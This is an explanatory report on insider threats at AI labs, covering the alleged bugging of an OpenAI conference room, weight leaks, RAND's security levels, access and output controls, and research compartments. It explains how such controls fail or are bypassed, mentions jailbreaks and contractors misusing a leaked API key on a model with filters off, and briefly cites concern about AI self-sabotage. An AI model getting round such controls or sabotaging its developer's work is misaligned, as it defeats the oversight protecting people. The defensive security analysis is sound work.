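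The early evidence about the device was strong, but investigators could not recover or decrypt any file on its memory card, so they had little evidence of what it had captured. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports later allegations that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors said that he had not attended many of the meetings and that many of the discussions might contain trade secrets. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), they also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

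Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027 (凤凰网, *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026). His first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). Prosecutors emphasized his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. His lawyers responded that he had bought the family's tickets for a long paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026).

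Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The government has not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for Saudi Arabia, but it points to his contacts with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family. It also points out that a Saudi military official bought tickets for Alfozan's wife and son after the arrest. In November the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was ongoing.

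Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October but released him on a $1 million bond in late November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On November 25, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3.

### What file permissions could have prevented

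*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That advice is reasonable, but digital permissions could have done almost nothing about the recorder. A microphone picks up whatever people in the room discuss, including projects whose files the person who planted it could never open, and it leaves no entry in a file server's log.

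Alfozan already lacked OpenAI's permission to be in the room, but that evidently did not keep him out. The obvious controls here are locks, room inspections, cameras and the restricted buildings that some labs use for sensitive work.

Least privilege might have made the planning slightly harder. For example, OpenAI could have prevented its internal agent from telling an ordinary engineer where executives met outside partners. But many employees need to find meeting rooms, and someone who spends ten days near an executive suite can learn a lot by watching who comes and goes.

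The alleged uploads and photographs are a better test of file permissions. If Alfozan could open confidential files that his work didn't require, narrower access would have reduced what he could take. The public allegations don't establish whether he had such access. For files he did need, OpenAI could block uploads to personal storage, though an employee could still photograph the screen with a phone.

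### Theft of model weights

None of these cases involves a proven theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of independent experts, found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The later allegations against Alfozan do not establish one. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. However, OpenAI had an interest in reassuring its customers, and it made the statement before prosecutors reported the uploads.

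People with authorized copies have leaked the weights of less capable models. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. In both cases, the developer had let the weights leave its own systems and could then do little to control who copied them.

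The lack of a confirmed frontier case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen such weights. As with the CIA's tools, a quiet theft for a state might never be discovered, and a company that did notice might not want to tell investors. But a widely used stolen model would be fairly hard to hide, so the public record is better evidence against theft for open release than against theft for secret use.

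Most AI cases so far concern designs, code and research knowledge. This may be because such material is easier to carry than model weights and more useful to a rival with its own computing power, or because weights are better protected. Public cases can't show which explanation is right.

### The cases compared

The Ding and Akhter cases have led to convictions. The other entries summarize allegations.

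| Case | Permission held | Permission needed | Control that failed | How detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Reading confidential chip and data center files | Much of the same access, but no private copies | Upload monitoring | A later upload, then news of his startup, led Google to search old activity |
| Li, xAI | Access to Grok research and code | Probably most of it until he resigned | Limits on copying to personal devices | Routine log review, 17 days after the copying |
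| Liu, Apple | None officially, but file servers still let him in | None | Laptop return and server login checks | Not clear from public reports; the suit quotes his messages |
| Akhter brothers, Opexus | Power to delete government databases | None after dismissal | Closing both accounts before the meeting | Databases disappeared |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Looking up users' private details | Little or none | Checks on the reason for each lookup | Reported tip from intelligence officials |
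| Alfozan, OpenAI | Office entry and an internal agent, but no right to enter the executive room | Ordinary office access | Physical security of the room | Staff found the recorder; camera footage followed |

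## Limiting who can reach model weights

A computer has to read a model's weights whenever the model runs, so an AI lab can't cut off all access to them. But it can limit which programs read them, how many people control those programs and how quickly data can leave the machines. RAND describes most of the relevant controls and assigns them to its security levels.

### From training to serving

At each stage of a model's life, some program needs the weights, but the people responsible for it usually need only its results. The last column of this table lists weak points typical of software organizations, and not every lab will have all of them.

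| Stage | Needs to read the weights | Needs to write them | Can often reach them too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training job | The training job | Anyone who can submit jobs under the same machine account |
| Checkpoint storage | Jobs that resume training or make backups | The training job | Storage administrators and former team members |
| Evaluation | The program that runs the model | Nobody | Evaluators whose role covers the whole folder |
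| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuning job | The same job, but only to a new file | Researchers who could overwrite the original |
| Serving | The servers that answer users | One account that installs releases | Engineers who log in to repair servers, and possibly the cloud provider's staff |

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many chips, and the training job periodically saves a checkpoint so it can restart after a fault. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, reads the finished weights and should save its result separately. If a fine-tuning job can overwrite the original weights, an insider could change a model after its approval, as the SEC alleges a researcher did at Two Sigma.

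Engineers may occasionally need to read weights directly when a training run goes wrong, and researchers who study a model's inner workings may want to examine any part of it. Many more people can reach the weights indirectly, by editing a program that reads them. RAND therefore treats changes to such programs as sensitive, like direct access, from SL2 upward.

### Fewer copies

At SL2, RAND wants weights stored only on servers, not laptops. Researchers may still copy them between servers, as long as every copy has the same protection and the lab regularly searches for copies that don't. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, and employees can't create another. To set up a new data center, several people, including a senior executive, must approve a fixed number of copies.

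A lab that wants to keep its model weights only in approved locations first has to find existing copies and delete or move any stored elsewhere. It can then configure its storage systems to block weights from being saved outside those locations. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a block of this kind among the company's controls.

The search can miss less obvious copies. A crashed server may save the contents of its memory to a file, and an engineer may have made a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A fine-tuned model also contains most of what is valuable in the original. A thief needs only one badly protected copy, however well the lab guards the others. But having fewer copies makes the model easier to destroy, so at least one backup should be out of reach of the administrators who manage the rest.

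### Running a model without reading its weights

Authorized users at SL3 cannot directly read any copy of the weights. They work through an interface that makes copying difficult, for which RAND offers three designs.

One design lets researchers use the model through a short list of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a researcher sends text and gets text back. For fine-tuning, she can send the numbers that represent an input and receive the numbers from the model's final layer. She then sends gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and receives the matching gradients for the input. The service does all the computation in between, so she never sees the weights.

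Even if such a function returns only one weight, a script can call it repeatedly until it has them all. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with arbitrary loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors, because someone could write one whose scores reveal the weights.

Researchers who need more freedom can run any code inside a closed environment that releases very little data. RAND's remaining design is an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. People there can read everything but take away only what they remember or write down. This design suits research on a model's inner workings, though it costs more and is hard to provide for many people. Popular software for such research and for debugging fails the SL3 standard because it gives users the full weights.

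RAND would allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. The experts it interviewed disagreed about such numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorized people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Good interfaces ease this conflict because researchers who can do their work without reading the weights are hardly affected by losing permission to read them.

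Anthropic has tested isolated networks, the most restrictive approach, on a small scale. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to Anthropic (2026), it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, although it had not concentrated on matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that serve models into isolated environments soon. The update gives no figure for the lost productivity, which other labs would want to know.

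Restricting access to the weights doesn't prevent people from misusing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets programs use a model. They used it to run Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which had its filters for dangerous biology turned off. Nobody took any weights. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out.

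### Temporary access

Some people will still need direct access now and then. Just-in-time access and two-party authorization usually work together in such cases. Suppose an engineer has to examine a damaged checkpoint:

1. She files a request that names the checkpoint, the operation, the reason and the time she needs.
2. The system verifies that she belongs to the group allowed to ask, and she confirms her identity with a hardware key.
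3. A second authorized person reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. The system issues a credential that works only for that checkpoint and expires after, say, two hours.
5. The log records the reason and the approver alongside each read.

This sequence fixes two weaknesses of the ordinary checkpoint request. The log now includes a purpose that a reviewer can question, and nobody has to remember to remove the permission. At SL3, RAND requires that no one have persistent access to the weights. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from October 2024 that closely resemble these steps, with a hardware prompt, a written justification and another employee's approval.

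Making access expire limits how long someone has it, but not how much data they can copy. At 10 megabytes a second, someone can copy 72 gigabytes in two hours. Inside a data center, where connections can carry 10 gigabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes under two minutes. Temporary access therefore also needs a limit on outgoing data.

Time-limited access can also turn back into standing access if engineers renew their credentials out of habit and the system approves the renewals automatically. Labs usually also need an emergency route for outages at night, and an insider may be able to use it by reporting an outage. People who can request access remain a risk even when none of them currently has it. Anthropic recognizes this by including people who can request time-limited access in its definition of a "sophisticated" insider.

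### A second approver

At SL3, at least two people have to approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that there must be no way around this rule. Common bypasses include forcing a change through with a command and opening the files without the usual tools. Each approval also has to apply to one exact version of the code. Otherwise, an engineer could show a colleague harmless code and run something else.

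A rough calculation shows why labs want both fewer people and a second approver. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of turning against the lab in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The 0.1% is only an illustration. The chance that at least one of n people turns is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 1,500 people this is 78%, and for 40 people it is 4%. If an attack needs two of the 40, the lab is in danger only when at least two turn in the same year:

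1 − 0.999⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁹ ≈ 0.08%

On these assumptions, reducing the group cuts the yearly risk about twentyfold, and requiring two people cuts it about another fiftyfold. The final estimate slightly overstates the remaining risk, since two disloyal employees would still have to find each other without being reported.

The second reduction depends heavily on independence, and on approvers who catch every bad request. Approvers may say yes by default, as many managers do in access reviews. If q is the share of bad requests that an honest approver lets through, the yearly risk becomes roughly:

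3.8% × q + 0.08%

An approver who passes one bad request in ten raises the risk to almost 0.5%, about six times the original estimate, and one who passes half of them raises it to 2%. An insider who can choose the approver will pick the colleague who never asks questions, so the most lenient approver matters more than the average. A lab could estimate q by occasionally submitting harmless test requests that approvers ought to refuse, and it could have the system assign the approver to give insiders less choice.

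Even a careful approver can be deceived. An engineer may truthfully say she needs a checkpoint to fix a fault, then both fix the fault and copy the checkpoint. The approver can judge whether the task is real, but not what else she intends to do with the access.

Insiders also aren't compromised independently of one another. Opexus employed twin brothers who had already committed crimes together, and the Northern Bank robbers held hostage the families of both managers who could open the vault. Even a 0.1% annual chance of a single event compromising two people would more than double the estimate of 0.08%.

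An outsider who controls two employees' laptops can file a request from one and approve it from the other overnight, without help from a disloyal employee. For this reason, RAND's SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and putting it into effect. This gives the laptops' owners a working day to notice a change they didn't propose or approve. Repairs also take a day longer, which is probably acceptable for code that rarely changes.

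These figures don't apply if people outside the official list of 40 can also reach the weights. The calculation should also include anyone who can add a name to the list or edit a program that reads the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are large, a lab can make them slow to steal by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. A gateway between those machines and everything else tracks the total data sent by each account and by all accounts combined, and it slows or blocks anything over the limit.

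Copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, so an insider could finish over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 116 days. But a thief doesn't need the whole file. Labs often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would cut the copying time to 29 days. Part of a model may also be useful. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, which cuts the 116 days to less than 12. In the theft that xAI alleges, 17 days passed before the company noticed.

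RAND's suggested limits are much stricter than 100 kilobytes a second. For the SL3 environment in which researchers run their own code, RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, for up to 50 accounts, which could add up to 600 gigabytes a year. A lab that follows this advice should limit the total as well as each account, because an attacker who stole several accounts could combine their quotas.

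At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection to the place where the weights are stored, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can't carry more data. RAND gives 5% of the weights per year as an example limit and says finding the right figure will take more research. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year averages 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of text. A popular chatbot produces far more, so the lab would have to serve it from many separately limited installations, each with its own copy of the weights, which conflicts with the aim of having few copies.

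This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view is plausible for some uses. A limit interferes little with work in a research environment where people mostly read charts and short results, but it interferes a great deal with a system that serves millions of users.

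Limits on outgoing data fail if the data has another way out. A backup job may send whole checkpoints to a less protected site, or an insider may carry a disk out. The lab also has to move full copies between its own data centers, which requires an exemption that someone could abuse. Anthropic lists these limits among its controls and says they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. The extra time helps only if someone checks the alerts before the copying ends.

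### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips can compute only on decrypted weights. Someone who controls the server may therefore be able to read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a sealed area of the chip called a trusted execution environment.

The chip creates an encryption key inside the sealed area and never releases it. The lab encrypts the weights so that only this key can open them. The sealed area runs only code that the lab has audited and signed. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer, but has no function for sending out the weights or the key. An administrator who copies the server's disk or ordinary memory gets only encrypted data.

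RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed on this measure, even though they disagreed about much else at that level. In mid-2024, however, RAND judged the technology unready for production on the graphics chips that run AI models. The versions then available also did not protect against physical attacks, a weakness that matters most when the insider is a cloud provider's technician with physical access to the hardware.

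Confidential computing also shifts trust to whoever approves the signed code. If an insider can add a line to that code that sends out the weights without being noticed, the sealed area will run it, so the lab still needs careful two-party review. The approach works best for serving, where the code rarely changes, and worst for research, where people write new code every day.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of confidential computing throughout research and development as a candidate project in February 2026. In April the company instead chose the isolated research environment and a method of verifying that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering. By October a prototype of the verification method was running on live traffic.

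### Anthropic's commitments on insiders

Anthropic's policies show how one company has dealt with these problems, but we can't infer from them what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have promised.

ASL-3 is the stronger of Anthropic's two current sets of safeguards and covers models that could give meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, promised robust controls against "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones from the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first release under the standard, Claude Opus 4.

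The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are misleading because they describe access, not skill. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. An engineer on the training team therefore counts as sophisticated even if they have little skill, while a trained spy in the sales department counts as basic. The exclusion therefore covers the people who could most easily steal the weights.

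The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that can do AI research, it worried more about sabotage by the AI itself than about stolen weights.

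The argument about the weapons threat is incomplete because a single thief can give many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA. Having few possible thieves makes this less likely but does not reduce the harm if one succeeds.

Anthropic gave a different reason in its February 2026 risk report, saying that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would require security investments beyond what it had achieved. Both reasons can be true, but the second admits weakness more directly. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, so by Anthropic's own account, its ASL-3 protections fell short of SL3 at the time, despite the similar names.

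Anthropic's 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are far more demanding about insiders. The recommendations apply once AI can replace a company's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thinks developers should then be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe.

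But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally, because it thinks a safer world also depends on what other developers do. Its own goals are more modest. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. By July 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of security improvements meant to protect its weights and training. Anthropic also thinks it's plausible that its models could automate research as early as the beginning of 2027, which could be before those improvements are in place.

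### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include teams at those three companies. With an executive's backing, such a team could get unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude and, according to the post, could then probably extract the weights.

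An Anthropic employee replied that the policy excludes this threat. The employee read "insiders" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, much as CISA's broad definition does. The post's author objected that almost everyone else who had read the policy took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

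The employee then narrowed the claim, saying that only people with authorized access to the weights themselves counted as sophisticated insiders, and doubted that partners had thousands of them. The policy instead refers to access to the *systems* that process weights, and the employee couldn't explain the difference. Under the employee's definition, an ordinary data center technician would again be among the attackers that Anthropic promised to stop. The employee believed that the company met that promise, but added that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security and that the judgment was for others to make.

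Another participant argued that physical access is less useful than it sounds. Amazon has designed its servers so that no employee can log in to a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. The post's author replied that people with unlimited time alone with the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. RAND's remark about physical attacks on graphics chips in 2024 partly supports his argument, but neither side had tested the machines that hold Claude's weights.

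The author thought there was only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would try to steal a competitor's weights in the following year. Others thought even that was too high, because a company caught doing so would face criminal charges and lose its customers' trust. The dispute matters more for showing that two informed readers could disagree about whether the policy covered a whole class of people. The one who worked at Anthropic changed position during the argument.

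The employee promised to press for clearer wording. The 2026 rewrite removed the detailed list of attackers from the policy, and the July version mentions insiders without defining them. The February risk report still describes sophisticated insiders as people with access to systems that process model weights, and counts corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 security addresses. Neither document says whether a cloud provider's staff and executives are insiders.

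## Dividing research into compartments

Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because weights are large. A written description of a training method might fill twenty pages, or about 60 kilobytes of plain text. RAND's example limit for SL4 averages 1.6 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model, and at that rate someone could send the description in less than 40 seconds. A researcher could also explain the method to someone in conversation.

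A lab can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its algorithmic insights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Even knowledge of failures can be worth stealing, because it can spare a rival months of experiments on an approach that doesn't work.

A lab can't take an idea back once someone has learned it, so it has to limit who learns it. The usual way is to divide research into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see what is inside.

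### How RAND's experts rated the threats

RAND published the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026. It draws on twenty experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight without authorization. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The six new ones are drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning it from former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

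The experts gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers combined these answers into five-point scores and compared the strength of the attackers with that of the defenses. Where the gap looked too large or too small, they adjusted the security measures at that level.

Attacks through people worried the experts most. They thought that even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. Leaks through conversation are a particular problem in AI research because researchers like to discuss their work, and a stranger at a conference poster has a natural reason to ask about it. Former employees may not realize that something they know is a trade secret. A lab can remind employees of their confidentiality agreements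 when they leave, and compartments can reduce how much they know by then.

These rankings are expert opinion, not measurements of how often each attack happens or how well each defense works. An attack that experts consider feasible may still be rare. The participant list includes only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the people who would have to work inside the compartments had little influence on the rankings. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments instead, so it is hard to tell how closely the experts agreed.

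Two months after publication, OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room, an example of surveillance from inside a building. This supports including that attack on the list, but one case isn't enough to determine its rank.

### From informal sharing to separate buildings

RAND's scale for insights has five levels, like its scale for weights. Level 1 covers basic security and has no compartments. From Level 2 to Level 5, the divisions between compartments become progressively harder to cross.

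At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. They rely on judgment and custom, so nothing technical stops a colleague from forwarding a document. RAND thinks that this level costs little and that many AI developers may already meet it.

Level 3 formalizes the custom. The lab writes down what each compartment contains, gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about its subject, and keeps a list of approved people. The login system enforces the list, and monitoring software records transfers between compartments. Members sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join. This level also restricts copying and pasting into unmanaged applications, which might have blocked the route Linwei Ding used at Google.

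Each compartment gets its own encryption keys at level 4, so an administrator's key for one doesn't open another. If a program reads a protected file and writes a new one, the operating system also marks the new file as protected and stops it from being sent to an unapproved place. The system can't track information that a person remembers and retypes later.

At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in separate, shielded buildings and belong to only one compartment at a time. Anyone who transfers may have to wait out a cooling-off period. The lab bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel, and may require some employees to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say limiting people to one compartment is especially hard for AI research, which often needs people to combine ideas from several areas.

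### Dr. Chen's question

The study follows one request through all these levels. In its fictional example, Dr. Chen chooses training data at an AI company. Another team there has developed a recipe that trains models with much less computing power than competitors need. Chen wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, so that her team can decide what to collect next.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker with her account gets |
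|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic security | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe and anything else in the channel |
| 1 | The full recipe, from the other team's repository | The recipe and other teams' insights, since any employee can open them |
| 2 | A summary from the other team's leader of how efficiency varies with the data | Her own team's material and the summary |
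| 3 | A similar summary with the techniques removed, through a monitored channel | Much the same, but unusual requests to other compartments raise an alert |
| 4 | A similar summary, after two people approve it, marked so that a leak can be traced to her | Much the same; even control of all her compartment's servers doesn't open the other one |
| 5 | A similar summary, which security staff check and two people hand over on a storage device | Only what is in her compartment, with no network connection to the other |

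From level 2 upward, Dr. Chen receives roughly the same information. The easiest change, sending her an answer instead of the recipe, therefore does the most to reduce what a thief could get from her account. The higher levels mainly protect against someone who breaks the rules or uses her account to attack the rest of the company. They may be worth having, but each adds people and delay to the same request.

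The example also assumes that the summary answers her question, but the person writing it may not know what matters to her work, and she may not know enough about the recipe to ask for what is missing. Several summaries together could also reveal more than any one of them. At level 3, monitoring might detect someone requesting many summaries, but it would be hard to tell whether that person was a spy or a researcher with a broad project.

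### How much compartments reduce losses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company was limiting knowledge of each "compute multiplier," its name for an innovation that makes training more efficient, to people who needed it. The purpose was to ensure that very few people could leak all the secrets, although more could leak one.

An illustrative calculation shows what this achieves. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and ten secrets, and each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows every secret, the chance of a leak is:

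1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Any leak exposes all ten secrets, so the lab loses an average of 6.3 a year. Now suppose the lab splits its staff into ten groups of 100 and tells each group one secret. The chance of losing any particular secret is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The average loss falls to just under one secret. But the chance that at least one secret leaks is still 63%, because the lab has as many potential leakers as before. The lab can reduce that chance only by telling some employees none of the secrets, or by making each employee less likely to leak.

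If 20 executives and system administrators still know or can open everything, there is about a 2% chance each year that all ten secrets leak together. An executive meeting room is also an attractive place to plant a microphone, because people there may discuss several projects that the lab keeps apart elsewhere.

### What AI labs do

OpenAI calls its version "tenting." The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, summarizing a July 2025 Financial Times report, says employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. People developing the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the tents separated code and data as well as conversations, and that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans.

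According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a person close to OpenAI's security team said that an episode involving the Chinese company DeepSeek had made OpenAI "much more rigorous." OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Tenting wouldn't prevent distillation, because anyone who can use a public model can collect its outputs. But tenting could make it harder for DeepSeek or anyone else to learn about unreleased work from an employee.

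OpenAI has since divided its offices too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report from November 2026 that describes "tented spaces," turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This keeps out colleagues with no reason to be there, but the lab is still a single compartment if everyone inside can read each other's work.

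Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring to address insider risk. It is unclear from this statement whether the company still divides its research as Amodei described in 2023. Anthropic had about 150 employees then, few enough that most could have known one another, and the same approach would be harder to run in a much larger company.

Google DeepMind has said little publicly about internal compartments. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, including by adding a six-month wait for some papers on generative AI. These restrictions keep ideas from outsiders for longer but don't limit which employees know them.

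None of this is enough to place a lab on RAND's scale. A lab can have codenames and project lists, which resemble level 3, and a separate building, which resembles part of level 5, and still let a large group of administrators read every project's files.

### A compartment for one project

Suppose a lab is training an unreleased model and wants to protect its new training method, its test results and its launch date. A separate compartment for each secret would be better than one for the whole project, even if some people then belong to all three. A single compartment would be simpler, but it would give the marketing staff access to the method and every engineer access to the launch date.

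The project's leader is well placed to propose the boundaries because she knows which details would help a competitor. But she also has reasons to restrict too much information, since secrecy can protect her team from criticism or keep another team from sharing the credit. Someone outside the project, such as a senior researcher working with the security team, should therefore approve the boundaries and hear complaints about them.

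For each person admitted to a compartment, the lab can record which secret they need, why they need it and when their access ends. The list has to include the people who maintain the storage and computers, and any AI assistant that can search the project's code. If the list names 30 researchers but another 200 engineers can open the same files through a shared cluster, 230 people have access to the compartment.

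A codeword helps only if it doesn't hint at the subject, and RAND advises treating the list that matches codewords to projects as sensitive too. Even a good codeword won't hide a project's existence for long if many people use it. The press reported on "Strawberry", OpenAI's codeword for o1, about two months before the model's release.

The compartment should also have an end date, or it will accumulate members and old files as an account accumulates permissions. Each secret in it can have its own end date. The launch date stops being secret on launch day, while the training method may stay valuable until competitors discover it or find something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a concept that outsiders can easily notice. Once o1 was public, OpenAI could no longer hide the general idea but could still protect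 the details of how it trained the model.

One workable rule is to open each compartment to the rest of the research staff after six months unless its owner gives a reason to renew it. When the restriction ends, the administrator removes the compartment's special permissions and replaces any shared keys. The lab should keep the list of former members, because part of what they know may still be sensitive. It should also tell them what they may discuss, since otherwise some will stay silent unnecessarily and others will reveal something still sensitive.

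A government contract gives the lab less freedom. The customer may decide who qualifies, for example by requiring a security clearance, and may want secrecy to last long after the work ends. If the contract's existence is secret, a shared calendar showing that six people have started visiting Washington may reveal it. Secrecy also hides the contract from employees who might object to it, which some managers will see as an advantage. An executive outside the project should check that the customer's security needs justify hiding the contract from those employees.

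### What secrecy costs

The experts in RAND's study broadly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but they disagreed about more expensive measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against hostile states. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be costly. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost, and neither side had measurements from an AI lab to settle the question.

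Public evidence from labs is limited. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration. The claim is plausible, but it leaves out how much work the company lost and whether the frustration faded as people got used to the rules.

Research on other kinds of secrecy gives some indirect evidence. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that they also impeded later inventions that could have built on it. Those orders hid inventions from the whole country, while a researcher in a tented project can still talk to the rest of her team, so secrecy should slow a lab's research less, though probably in the same way.

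Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran an experiment that comes closer to work inside one organization. Programmers competed to solve a computational biology problem, and some could see and reuse others' unfinished solutions while others had to wait until the end. Early sharing helped people improve their existing approaches but led them to try fewer different ones. Some duplication between compartments may therefore be useful, especially early in a project when nobody knows which approach will work. There is less reason for two teams to spend months building the same data-cleaning tool.

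Compartments probably do the most damage to debugging. Suppose a model suddenly gets worse during training because the new recipe handles very long documents badly, and the data team has just added thousands of them. Each team checks its own work and finds nothing wrong. An engineer with open access might notice the connection in an afternoon, but in a compartmented lab somebody first has to suspect a connection and then get permission to look for it. Oppenheimer relaxed the Manhattan Project's compartments at Los Alamos to avoid this kind of problem.

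A lab can reduce the delay with a quick procedure that gives a named engineer access to both compartments for a few days. This works for known problems, but nobody will request access to investigate an error they haven't noticed. If everyone who understands a method also helped invent it, they may all share the same mistaken assumption. Secrecy can also hide safety problems from the people evaluating the model.

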